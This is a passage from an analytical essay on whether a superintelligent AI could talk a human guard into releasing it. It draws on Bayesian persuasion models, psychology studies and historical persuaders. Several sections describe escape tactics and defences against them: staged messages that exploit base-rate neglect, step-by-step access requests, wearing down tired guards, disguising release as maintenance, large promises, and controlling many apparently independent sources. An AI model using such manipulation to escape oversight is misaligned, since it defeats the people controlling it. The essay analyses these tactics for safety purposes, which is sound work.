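A longer conversation would not help the persuader either. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that a prosecutor who orders more tests after seeing the early results could have built the whole sequence into the original design. Having hours to see what fails and try something else would therefore gain Yudkowsky's persuader nothing against this listener. Changing the story would not help, because a guard who reasons perfectly already includes every possible reason for opening the door, such as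 a fire, a court order or a cure for cancer, in the same 0.1 per cent chance that opening it is right.

### True claims and false ones

This ceiling is an average over true and false claims. The prosecutor gets every guilty defendant convicted, but only 43 per cent of the innocent ones. The figure for false claims matters much more to a guard, because being persuaded to release a safe AI does no harm.

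A perfect reasoner who acts only when 99 per cent sure expects to be wrong at most once in every hundred times they act. For every 99 times that a persuader convinces such a guard of the truth, it can therefore convince them of a falsehood only once. The ceiling for false claims is

*(belief at the start ÷ disbelief at the start) × (doubt allowed ÷ belief needed),*

where disbelief at the start is 1 minus the starting belief, and the doubt allowed is 1 minus the belief needed. For the guard, this comes to about 0.00001, or one in 99,000.

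| Belief at the start | Belief needed to act | Ceiling over all cases | Ceiling when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the judge) | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% (the guard) | 99% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring near-certainty, as the guard does, hardly changes the ceiling over all cases, but it lowers the ceiling for falsehoods by a factor of about a hundred. A hostile AI that could talk separately to 5,000 such guards would have only about a 5 per cent chance of deceiving even one of them.

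The ceiling over all cases also requires the guard's starting belief to be accurate. If half of all boxed AIs were actually safe, an honest AI with good evidence could convince this guard about half the time, so a high success rate would not by itself prove manipulation. The ceiling for false claims depends only on the guard's starting belief and on whether the guard understands how the persuader produces its evidence, not on how many AIs are safe.

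### Why a reputation for persuasion defeats itself

The judge has test results to look at, but a guard may have only the AI's arguments. How much should a convincing argument count? That depends on whether the speaker could have produced an equally convincing one for a falsehood:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of such an argument if it is false).*

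The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If an ordinary speaker can find a convincing argument for 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 9, so hearing a convincing argument should raise a listener's confidence in a claim from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If a brilliant speaker can find one for 99 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 1.1, and the listener's confidence should rise only to about 11 per cent. A speaker who can find a convincing argument for any claim has a ratio of 1 and should not move the listener at all.

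So the better a speaker is known to be at defending falsehoods, the weaker the evidence its arguments provide, even when they support true claims. This adds to the disadvantage of a sealed AI, whose guard knows exactly what they are talking to.

The same reasoning applies to a speaker who never lies. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law requires the arguer to say only true things, but the arguer can leave some out. Suppose there are ten possible signs, such as a blue stamp, and each independently appears on 60 per cent of boxes with a diamond and 40 per cent of empty ones. The arguer points out four, which is the average number on an empty box. A buyer who starts at even odds and counts only those four signs ends up 84 per cent sure of a diamond. But the arguer would have mentioned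 a fifth sign if the box had one, so a buyer who counts the other six as missing ends up only 31 per cent sure.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes living by this reasoning in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and decided to believe the professors. If somebody now gives him a brilliant argument for a different history of the Bronze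 Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but not change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian action, because when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and stick with his "prior", the belief he started with.

No argument will persuade a listener who really follows this defence, however clever the speaker. But the listener will also reject every true argument of the same kind. A guard who ignores everything an AI says will ignore it when it correctly reports a fire. Alexander thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He confines his own helplessness mostly to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

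Someone who defers to the professors is still only as hard to fool as the professors are. Alexander says most people protect themselves by refusing beliefs that sound "weird", but this doesn't protect them from a harmful request that sounds ordinary.

Some arguments keep their value even when the speaker is brilliant. If a listener can check each step of a mathematical proof, it hardly matters who wrote it, because nobody can write a valid proof of something false, so the likelihood ratio stays high. A guard could safely accept such a proof from a hostile AI, but nobody yet knows how to prove a claim like "it is safe to let me out" in this way.

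### Mistakes about evidence

In an online discussion also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, one participant suggested using Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to work out how people could learn from an AI without falling victim to its persuasion. Another replied that in the real world the AI might get the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. This is the main objection to being reassured by the model's limit on persuasion, and how serious it is depends on what mistake the judge makes.

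Some people give evidence the wrong weight. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) returns to the prosecutor example, using a method that *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) developed for listeners who make many kinds of mistakes. If the judge moves only half as far as the evidence warrants, the highest possible conviction rate falls from 60 to 43 per cent. If she moves one and a half times as far as it warrants, the rate rises to 69 per cent. The same mistakes make little difference with the cautious guard. The highest chance that an overreacting guard opens the door is about 0.15 per cent instead of 0.1, and an underreacting guard would never open it, since even proof would leave them only 50 per cent sure. So a listener's irrationality does not automatically help the persuader.

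It helps the persuader much more if the listener forgets how unlikely the claim seemed at first, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Kobayashi proves that a persuader gains by releasing information to such a listener in stages, whereas stages make no difference to a perfect reasoner. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each new message makes the guard replace the old odds with their square root before considering the message itself. If the AI sends messages that contain no evidence, a guard who starts at 0.1 per cent moves to 3 per cent after the first message, 15 after the second and 30 after the third. More empty messages would bring the guard close to 50 per cent, but never above it. Real people surely don't forget this fast, but anyone who forgets at all in this way is easier to persuade over hours than in a minute, so Yudkowsky was right to care about the length of the conversation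 with such a listener.

The buyer who reaches 84 per cent takes selected evidence at face value, and people often make the same mistake in laboratory experiments. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, added numbers from the other side if there were fewer than three, and left out the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

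Someone who had guessed "above" might see 130, 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so they are probably around 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Many participants answered as if the missing numbers did not exist. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either got the estimate exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely.

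Enke also found that people ignored missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out. A persuader could exploit this by keeping the listener busy. But an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half, so a trained guard should do better than these participants. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong signs of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from each other's results.

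The rule that beliefs must average out to where they began fails when the listener ignores how the persuader selects facts. If the persuader always has some favourable facts to mention, and the listener never wonders about the others, the listener's belief rises every time. How far it can rise then depends on which facts exist and how well the persuader chooses among them.

Intelligence should help a great deal in choosing which facts to present. Forty facts allow about a trillion selections, and each fact can change the meaning of the others. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) proves that finding a selection that pushes a listener's belief past a given level is, in the worst case, as hard as a large family of difficult search problems. Checking a selection that somebody else has found is easy, which helps to explain why people accept stories they could never have put together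 themselves, even when all the facts are public. The number of selections doubles with every added fact, so even a superintelligence could not try them all when there are many facts. But Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, and a persuader needs only a good selection, not the best one. The proof also assumes that the listener takes the chosen facts at face value. A clever selection has much less power over a listener who asks why the speaker chose those facts.

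A listener may also fail to notice that several sources are really one. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a persuader who wants to leave a listener at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is right. The listener starts out thinking both answers equally likely. With a single source, the persuader can succeed at most one time in three, because a perfect reasoner who is at least two-thirds sure is right at least two times in three.

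A persuader with three sources can fool a listener half the time, even if each source is right two-thirds of the time, as the listener believes. In half of cases, the persuader arranges for all three to be right, and in the other half, for only one to be right. The listener sides with the majority because they take the sources to be independent. With ten sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the persuader succeeds two times in three. As the number of sources grows, the success rate approaches 100 per cent, and the persuader can produce any belief it likes.

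Of the departures from perfect reasoning considered here, this one does the most to remove the limit on how far a persuader can move a listener. Levy and colleagues present it as a worst case, in which the persuader controls every source and the listener suspects nothing. A guard with one text terminal is not in this danger, but someone who gets their news, advice and many of their acquaintances through the internet might be, if one AI ran many of the accounts.

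People also need a way to interpret facts, and a persuader can offer one. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) models listeners as preferring whichever interpretation best fits what they already know. This limits the persuader, because the better an interpretation fits, the less it changes anyone's mind. Persuaders do better when they can tell each listener a different story in private, as a chatbot can. A perfect reasoner would have decided in advance what each possible fact would mean, so nobody could supply an interpretation afterwards.

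Galperti (2015) analyses persuaders who understand the world better than their audience and can surprise it with possibilities it had never considered. Even a careful reasoner cannot use Bayes' rule to respond to something to which they had given no probability at all. A superintelligence would presumably know of many such things. After a real surprise, the listener has to form new starting beliefs, so the earlier limit on persuasion, which depended on the old ones, no longer applies. A sensible guard might respond to any surprise by shutting the terminal, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees it.

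### Wants, tiredness and offers

The ceiling on persuasion also assumes that the listener has fixed, consistent aims and never acts by accident. If these assumptions fail, a persuader can succeed without changing the listener's beliefs.

Suppose a guard has inconsistent preferences. The guard would rather give the AI an offline library than keep it sealed, because the library seems harmless. The guard would also rather replace the library with a slow, supervised internet connection, because that saves the work of updating the library. But given a direct choice between the connection and a sealed AI, the guard would keep it sealed. An AI that proposes the library, then the connection, and then stops asking gets the connection without presenting any evidence. The ceiling on belief still holds, but it no longer limits what the guard does. The guard can avoid this by comparing every proposal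 with the original arrangement as well as the latest one.

Tired people sometimes fail to act on their beliefs, contrary to the assumption made so far. Suppose a tired guard has a 1 per cent chance of carelessly granting any single request. After 100 requests, the chance of at least one lapse is 63 per cent, whatever the guard believes about the AI. The AI needs only persistence for this, not great intelligence. Simple precautions also work well against it. If a second, equally tired guard has to approve each request, and the two lapse independently, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

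Flattery is harder to classify. A guard might take the AI's compliments as a sign of goodwill, but a perfect reasoner would not, since a hostile AI would pay the same compliments and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A guard may also enjoy being the only person who understands the machine, which creates a motive for believing in it that has nothing to do with evidence. Belief formed this way can rise without a balancing chance that it will fall. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that humans believe what they have incentives to believe, and that the incentives will favour believing AIs. Someone whose job, friendships and self-respect all come to depend on an AI being trustworthy may need little argument from the AI to believe that it is.

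An offer of something valuable lowers the confidence that the listener needs before acting. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments from their model, and an example shows why. If rightly freeing the AI has a benefit of 1 and wrongly freeing it has a harm of 99, a guard who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is safe expects to lose about 98.9 by opening the door. If the guard were offered a payment worth more than that to them, they would open the door without changing their beliefs about safety.

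A sealed AI can offer the guard little except promises, which are worth nothing unless the guard believes them. But if a promise is large enough, the guard needs to believe it only slightly. If a cure for the guard's dying child would be worth 10,000 on the same scale, a 1 per cent chance that the AI would deliver it is enough, so the high standard of proof no longer protects the guard. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lives by it. In this case, refusing to follow an argument they cannot fault protects people better than careful calculation would.

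### Convincing a determined opponent of a falsehood

Suppose someone has argued for years, correctly, that a certain AI is dangerous. Could a superintelligence talk them into sincerely believing the AI is safe?

If this opponent reasoned perfectly, initially gave the claim one chance in a thousand of being true and demanded 99 per cent certainty, the machine would succeed at most once in 99,000 attempts. If the opponent had decided to ignore all its arguments, it would never succeed by arguing. Real opponents fall between these two and ordinary, fallible listeners. They have thought about the question, they know who is speaking and what it wants, and they can stop, sleep on it or ask a colleague. Each of these helps them judge how the evidence reached them, which they must be able to do for the low limit on the machine's success to apply.

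McKenna (2025) suggests in *Sophistry on steroids?* that evolved suspicion of untrustworthy speakers may limit how persuadable humans are. Such suspicion amounts to a rough, instinctive estimate of the likelihood ratio. How well people notice false claims in practice, and whether some inputs could influence them without passing through their reasoning, are questions for experiments.

If the superintelligence changed a perfect reasoner's mind by reasoning, it was probably right, since someone who is justifiably 99 per cent sure is rarely wrong. This does not follow for anyone else. The seller of the empty box said nothing untrue, yet a buyer who did the arithmetic correctly on the four signs still became 84 per cent sure that it held a diamond. An opponent's conversion would therefore be weak evidence that the superintelligence was right, unless the opponent had been able to check the arguments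 in some way that the superintelligence did not control.

A hostile system would probably do best to leave the opponent's main belief alone, because people are much less guarded about claims they haven't been arguing over. Someone who would demand 99 per cent certainty before releasing an AI might need to be only 90 per cent sure that what looks like routine maintenance is harmless before approving it, and might already be 95 per cent sure. The ceiling on the AI's chance of success is then 100 per cent, since it only has to ask. A perfect reasoner would remember that a hostile AI might disguise its release as maintenance, and would apply the stricter standard to both requests. A human opponent might miss that connection and release the AI while still firmly believing that nobody should.

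## Weighing the evidence from animals, clever people and famous persuaders

People who argue about extreme persuasion often cite cases where one side had a large advantage, such as humans over animals, brilliant people over ordinary ones, or captors over prisoners. None of these cases involves a superintelligence, so each is useful only to the extent that it resembles a superintelligence persuading people.

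### Cats, emus and people who can read

In his 2016 talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking would get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats for his whole career and still not be able to talk an unwilling cat into the carrier. Cegłowski defends choosing a severely disabled man by pointing out that an AI on a server would have no body and would have to talk to people to get what it wants. Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be using muscle, and the cat might put up a good fight. Cegłowski also cites the Australian army, which tried to massacre emus in the 1930s with machine guns mounted on trucks but failed when the birds scattered.

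The cat examples show that intelligence achieves little without a suitable way to communicate. A person can't explain to a cat that the vet will cure its infection. Cegłowski adds that a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. This is less convincing, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and humans have nothing comparable from which to learn what cats want.

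MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that an AI with an internet connection can do most of what it would otherwise need a body to do. It could trade shares, rent computers and employ people, so if it had to deal with a reluctant cat, it could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Even Einstein could train the cat with rewards instead of using force, given enough time. The paper's main point is that people are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text alone, because they cooperate far more and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

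The point about abstract ideas does support the case for extreme persuasion, though hiring and blackmail do not, because they are not persuasion. A written warning can make someone run from a fire they cannot see or smell, and there is no comparable way to make a cat run.

But language also gives people defences that cats lack. A guard can ask why the AI is saying something, consult a colleague, or follow a rule written by someone who has never met the AI. The guard can also learn from a stranger's mistake, whereas a cat learns to fear the carrier from its own trips to the vet. In Cegłowski's example, visitors in robes make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming, but their listener can still conclude that they belong to a cult because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. MIRI objects that appearances are useful only up to a point. Many people have wrongly believed they could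 fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Language could therefore make people easier or harder to control than cats, depending on how well they use these defences.

MIRI answers the emu example by saying that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also developed genetically modified mosquitoes that father only sons, which could in principle wipe out a species. These successes came from engineering, and most don't influence what the animal wants. Poisoned bait comes closest to manipulation because it exploits the rat's appetite, but rats defend themselves by being wary of unfamiliar food. The exterminator can also try again after every failure, whereas a guard who becomes suspicious can end the contest.

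### Whether cleverer people persuade better

Comparing people with each other avoids the problem with cats, because people can all use language. Leadership is the best-studied form of influence. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders would be the better leader about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

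Leadership was more strongly related to how intelligent other people thought a leader was than to the leader's test scores. Seeming clever may matter more than being clever, but people may also assume that successful leaders are intelligent. Leaders also have to plan and make good decisions, so even the small correlation between intelligence and leadership may have little to do with persuasion.

Selling is closer to persuasion, and the evidence there is mixed. Vinchur and colleagues (1998) found that salespeople's general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with ratings of their performance but only 0.04 with their sales. Striving for achievement correlated 0.41 with sales. Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal (2010), in *Drivers of sales performance*, reviewed research from 1982 to 2008 and found a clearer role for cognitive ability. On a similar scale, its separate contribution to performance was 0.23,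 slightly less than those of adapting to the customer (0.27) and knowledge related to selling (0.28). But the studies they reviewed measured performance in several ways, including reports by managers and by the salespeople themselves.

An AI could acquire that kind of knowledge on a scale no salesperson can match. In MIRI's comparison from medicine, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years handles about 100,000 visits, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of those records would gain the equivalent of about 50,000 years of experience. An AI could learn from sales records in the same way, so it might outsell people mainly because it had learned from more customers.

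Intelligence also seems to help people lie, at least when they have no time to prepare. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023), Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues asked 400 Polish adults to argue for both their real opinion and its opposite on divisive topics. Each participant spoke about one topic without preparation and had at least five minutes to write about another. Other people then read the texts and transcripts and judged which were sincere. Participants who were better at solving unfamiliar visual puzzles told more believable lies when speaking, but not when writing.

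Quick thinking also helps people seem charismatic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, people who answered general knowledge questions and did visual tasks faster seemed more charismatic to their friends, whatever their IQ. A machine would think far faster than any person. But Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues' result suggests that quick thinking helps less when the other side has time to prepare, so a superintelligence might have a bigger advantage over a lone speaker than over a team of writers with a week to work on a message.

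### A peak at an IQ of 120

Some psychologists think that too much intelligence makes a leader less influential. In 1985, Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which people can follow a leader who is up to about 16 IQ points cleverer than they are, while anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential rival. The leader's influence is then

*share of the group who are less intelligent but can follow − share who are more intelligent and can challenge.*

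For a group with an average IQ of 100 and the usual spread, the model gives these results:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow | Can challenge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

In a group of average intelligence, influence is highest at an IQ of 119. The ideal leader of a cleverer group has a higher IQ, always about 18 or 19 points above the group's average.

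*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the model on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight people rated each manager, including subordinates, colleagues and a supervisor, and 171 of the managers had taken a twelve-minute intelligence test. The researchers expected ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124. After they allowed for personality, age, sex, company and country, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

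The evidence that ratings fall above the peak comes from few people. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 scored above the peak and only about ten above 128. The ratings also measure how good a leader each manager seemed, and Antonakis and colleagues warn that very intelligent leaders may be more effective than they look. They ask for larger and more varied samples before anyone draws firm conclusions.

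The way companies choose middle managers could also produce a peak. Suppose companies quickly promote people who are both brilliant and good with others. The brilliant people left in middle management would then tend to be awkward, and ratings would fall among the most intelligent managers even if intelligence did no harm. Antonakis and colleagues point out that a disproportionate number of the heads of America's largest companies do come from the top 1 per cent of intelligence.

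Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a similar turning point in the lives of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They compared cognitive ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, and found no level at which more ability stopped helping. But doing well in life is a much broader outcome than influencing others. Among American presidents, for example, estimated intelligence correlates strongly (0.55) with historians' ratings of their performance, yet the most brilliant presidents won office by the narrowest margins. That fits the idea that intelligence helps more with governing than with winning votes, although there have been too few presidents to be sure.

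### Beyond the range of human scores

All these studies compare people within a restricted range of intelligence, and a trait explains little about a group whose members hardly differ in it. Companies rarely promote people with very low scores, so managers' scores are closer together than those of the general population, and the correlation between intelligence and leadership looks weaker than it would if anyone could become a manager. Judge and colleagues corrected for this, which raised their correlation from 0.21 to 0.27. Outcomes can also vary too little for intelligence or any other trait to explain much, as in a 2026 experiment where human persuaders differed only slightly in how much they persuaded people.

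The other problem can't be corrected statistically. The managers' IQs ran from about 82 to 146, and a curve fitted to those scores gives no information about a mind far outside that range. The data therefore give no reason to think that the downward curve continues until a superintelligence would be a terrible leader.

A better way to extend the result is to ask whether the cause of the peak would affect a machine. Simonton assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because simple language would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A manager addressing a whole department has this problem, but an AI in private conversations can explain something simply to one person and technically to the next, without either hearing the other version. If it can do this well, the fall above 120 isn't evidence about how persuasive it would be.

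Simonton also had a simpler model, in which people accept anyone who seems cleverer than they are. In this model, influence never falls as intelligence rises, but the model doesn't predict extreme persuasion either. Someone with an IQ of 132 is already cleverer than about 98 per cent of people, so a superintelligence could gain only the remaining 2 per cent. But the model counts only how many people are less clever than the speaker, and leaves out the possibility that a much cleverer speaker would find better things to say. The human studies are therefore good evidence that extra intelligence doesn't always bring a similar gain in influence, but very weak evidence about how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

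### What determined human persuaders achieved

Evidence also comes from persuaders who had unusual advantages, such as weeks of contact or control over what the listener heard. In the 1970s, many people believed that the Unification Church, a religious movement founded in Korea, brainwashed its recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops around London in 1979, and reported the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. Everyone in the study had chosen to attend, so the proportion who joined would have been much lower among the general public.

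Captors in the Korean War had much more control. They held American prisoners, who were often hungry and afraid, for up to three years and made many of them attend political lessons. When the war ended, about 4,400 Americans returned home and 21, or about one in 200, refused, although many more had cooperated in smaller ways, such as by signing statements.

About two-thirds of the Chinese prisoners on the other side refused to return to communist China. Many of them had earlier fought for the Nationalists, who by then ruled Taiwan, and anti-communist prisoners used violence to control some of the camps. The contrast suggests that the prisoners' earlier loyalties and the threat of force mattered more than the captors' skill at persuasion.

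The best measurements of persuasion come from elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. It added nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. Contact long before an election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect faded before they voted.

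Campaigns did better when they first found out whom they could persuade. Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to find which groups of voters responded to its message, then concentrated on them. According to Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than the usual targeting would have. The average gain from targeted persuasion was much smaller, about 1.65 percentage points according to Mother Jones, and applied only to a small part of the electorate.

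These results show that brief contact rarely changes a choice people have already thought about, especially when they know each candidate's party and hear from both sides. They are much weaker evidence about a persuader who talks to someone every day for months, or who asks for something the listener has never considered.

The closest human imitation of an AI talking its way out of confinement is a role-play that Yudkowsky devised. Some of the players acting as gatekeepers agreed to release the AI, but the players have not published the transcripts, and a few games between volunteers cannot show how reliably such persuasion would work.

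### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses evidence of this kind to argue, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), that people are much less gullible than most people think. He compares communication to diet. An animal that eats only one plant needs few defences against poison, while omnivores such as rats and humans try many foods and must be careful about each. Similarly, humans accept more information from each other than other animals do, and have evolved better ways of checking it. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look at the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart.

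On this view, language opened people to persuasion and their defences developed along with it. Mercier also disputes the idea that exhaustion or distraction makes people believe anything. Since accepting a surprising claim takes more thought than rejecting it, he expects people who cannot think properly to become more stubborn. This is reassuring about beliefs, but a tired guard could still act by mistake, for example by pressing the wrong button.

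One objection is that people are bad at spotting lies. A review of 247 samples, which Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite, found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Mercier answers that outside the laboratory people rely less on a speaker's manner than on whether the claim is plausible and whether the speaker would lose anything by lying. The second check may fail against a superintelligence, because listeners might not know what it wants or be able to punish it.

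Mercier also argues that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. Cegłowski gives an example from his own life. In his twenties, he used to listen to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont. He would arrive terrified, or stop under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", but the show only made him pull over for a while and didn't change how he lived.

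Some false beliefs have enormous effects. Bernard Madoff ran a fraudulent investment fund for decades, and even professional investors trusted him with their savings. In 1978, more than 900 people died at cult leader Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, many by taking poison on his instructions. Mercier's argument is about what usually happens, and these cases show that exceptions can be extreme.

Madoff and Jones, however, relied on more than clever conversation. Madoff paid out steady returns for years, and clients recommended him to their friends. Jones's followers had known him for years and lived in a remote place he controlled, and armed guards surrounded them when they died. Both men spent a long time creating the conditions under which people normally trust someone, which got them past the ordinary checks. An AI might be able to do the same if it could give people good advice for years,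 but it could not do so in one evening with a guard.

### Dictators and the problem of luck

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers doubts about extreme persuasion by arguing that if Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon could gain so much power over other people, a superintelligence could too. The essay was a reply to a friend who thought that nobody gains power easily because societies adapt to anyone who tries to exploit them. It grants that dictators had to work within limits, but argues that their power would be more than enough for an AI's purposes.

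It is less clear how much of that power came from persuasion. In the two free elections of 1932, Hitler's party won 37 and then 33 per cent of the vote. He became chancellor the following January because a few conservative politicians thought they could control him. After that he could use the police and the radio as well as his speeches. Sceptics can point out that he never persuaded a majority in a free election, but people worried about AI can reply that misleading a few well-placed people was enough.

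Influence over a few people depends heavily on who they are. Grigori Rasputin gained great power over the last Russian tsar and his wife, who believed he could help their haemophiliac son. Many others at court distrusted him, and a group of nobles murdered him. His success with two desperate parents is weak evidence of how well he could have persuaded anyone else.

The persuaders we remember are also the ones whose circumstances favored them. If 10,000 equally skilled people try to start a revolution and each has one chance in a thousand, about ten will succeed. Biographers will credit those ten with extraordinary magnetism, although the other 9,990 had just as much. To find out how much skill matters, we would have to compare the successful leaders with the ones who failed, and most of those who failed left few records.

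*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that luck explains only part of dictators' rise to power. Most dictators wanted power unusually badly and pursued it with ingenuity, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. If such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, it probably helps people gain power. That inference is fair, but ambition and planning could help people gain power without making them more persuasive.

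The essay adds that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who make progress. Making more attempts reduces the role of luck, and can work even if the AI makes no one more charming. This argument makes a patient AI with many helpers look more dangerous, but the strategy relies on numbers and money at least as much as on persuasive skill.

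Religions are a better example of persuasion that lasts for centuries, but adults are hard to convert even to a religion. The essay notes that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers, because adults already hold competing beliefs. It suggests that an AI could start with children, as religions do, and that a god who answers prayers would be much easier to believe in. But raising a generation of believers would take decades, which would give adults time to notice.

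## Deciding whether human minds are unpredictable in principle

Lenin and Jim Jones could not know in advance which words would work on whom. If a superintelligence could calculate how a particular person would respond to any message, it could test a million messages on its model of that person and send only the best one, without needing luck or practice on real listeners. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that no machine could ever make such predictions. Some point out that people can defy a forecast. Others argue that physics may make part of the brain's state impossible to measure, that tiny differences grow too fast to track, or that brains are too complex to model mathematically.

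### A person set on proving the forecast wrong

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers someone whose main aim is to make a predictor wrong. He calls such a person contrapredictive, which means that

*value of surprising the predictor > value of the best option − value of the worst.*

Suppose someone values porridge at 5, prunes at 3 and surprising a predictor at 3. Unexpected prunes are then worth 6, more than the 5 for porridge the predictor expected. Scriven thinks such motives are common in cards, business, love and war.

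This person could toss a coin, which would leave the predictor with one chance in two. Scriven argues that they can do better if they know everything the predictor knows about them and have time to work out what follows from it:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will choose porridge.
2. The person has the same information, so they can do the same calculation and learn the forecast.
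3. They choose prunes, because the surprise is worth more to them than the porridge.
4. The forecast is therefore false, so correct information cannot have implied it.

The same steps rule out a forecast of prunes. The predictor gains nothing by expecting defiance and reversing the forecast, because the person can follow that reasoning too. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help either, since the person can work it out without seeing it.

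David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this proof has a hidden assumption that the predictor can finish calculating what the person will do and the person can finish calculating what the predictor will forecast. But the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to work out. In a simple version, each needs at least one step more than the other takes. If the person takes 100 steps, the predictor needs 101, but then the person needs 102. They can't both take enough steps, so at least one of them always runs out of time.

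Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, some person could evade it, but they deny that anyone could evade every predictor. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. Scriven could instead imagine a person who postpones the choice until their own calculation is finished. But if the predictor is equally patient, neither of them ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

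The part of the proof that survives describes a contest won by whoever calculates better. An unaided guard would lose to a superintelligence, though a guard with an equally capable computer might not. A real guard could also keep the door shut by forever postponing the decision to open it, an option the proof leaves out.

### Forecasts that nobody reveals

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, asked what kind of forecast would show that a choice was not free. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he proposes a test in which an observer who knows everything about your brain writes down what you will do and hands you the note. If the observer predicts a sneeze already well under way, you will sneeze whatever you think of the note. But if the observer predicts that you will have porridge rather than prunes for breakfast, the note is "merely an invitation to choose how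 to act".

Reading the note changes your brain, so the observer's calculation no longer describes it. If the observer revises the note to allow for that change, reading the revised note changes your brain too, and the note needs another revision. MacKay thinks this goes on forever.

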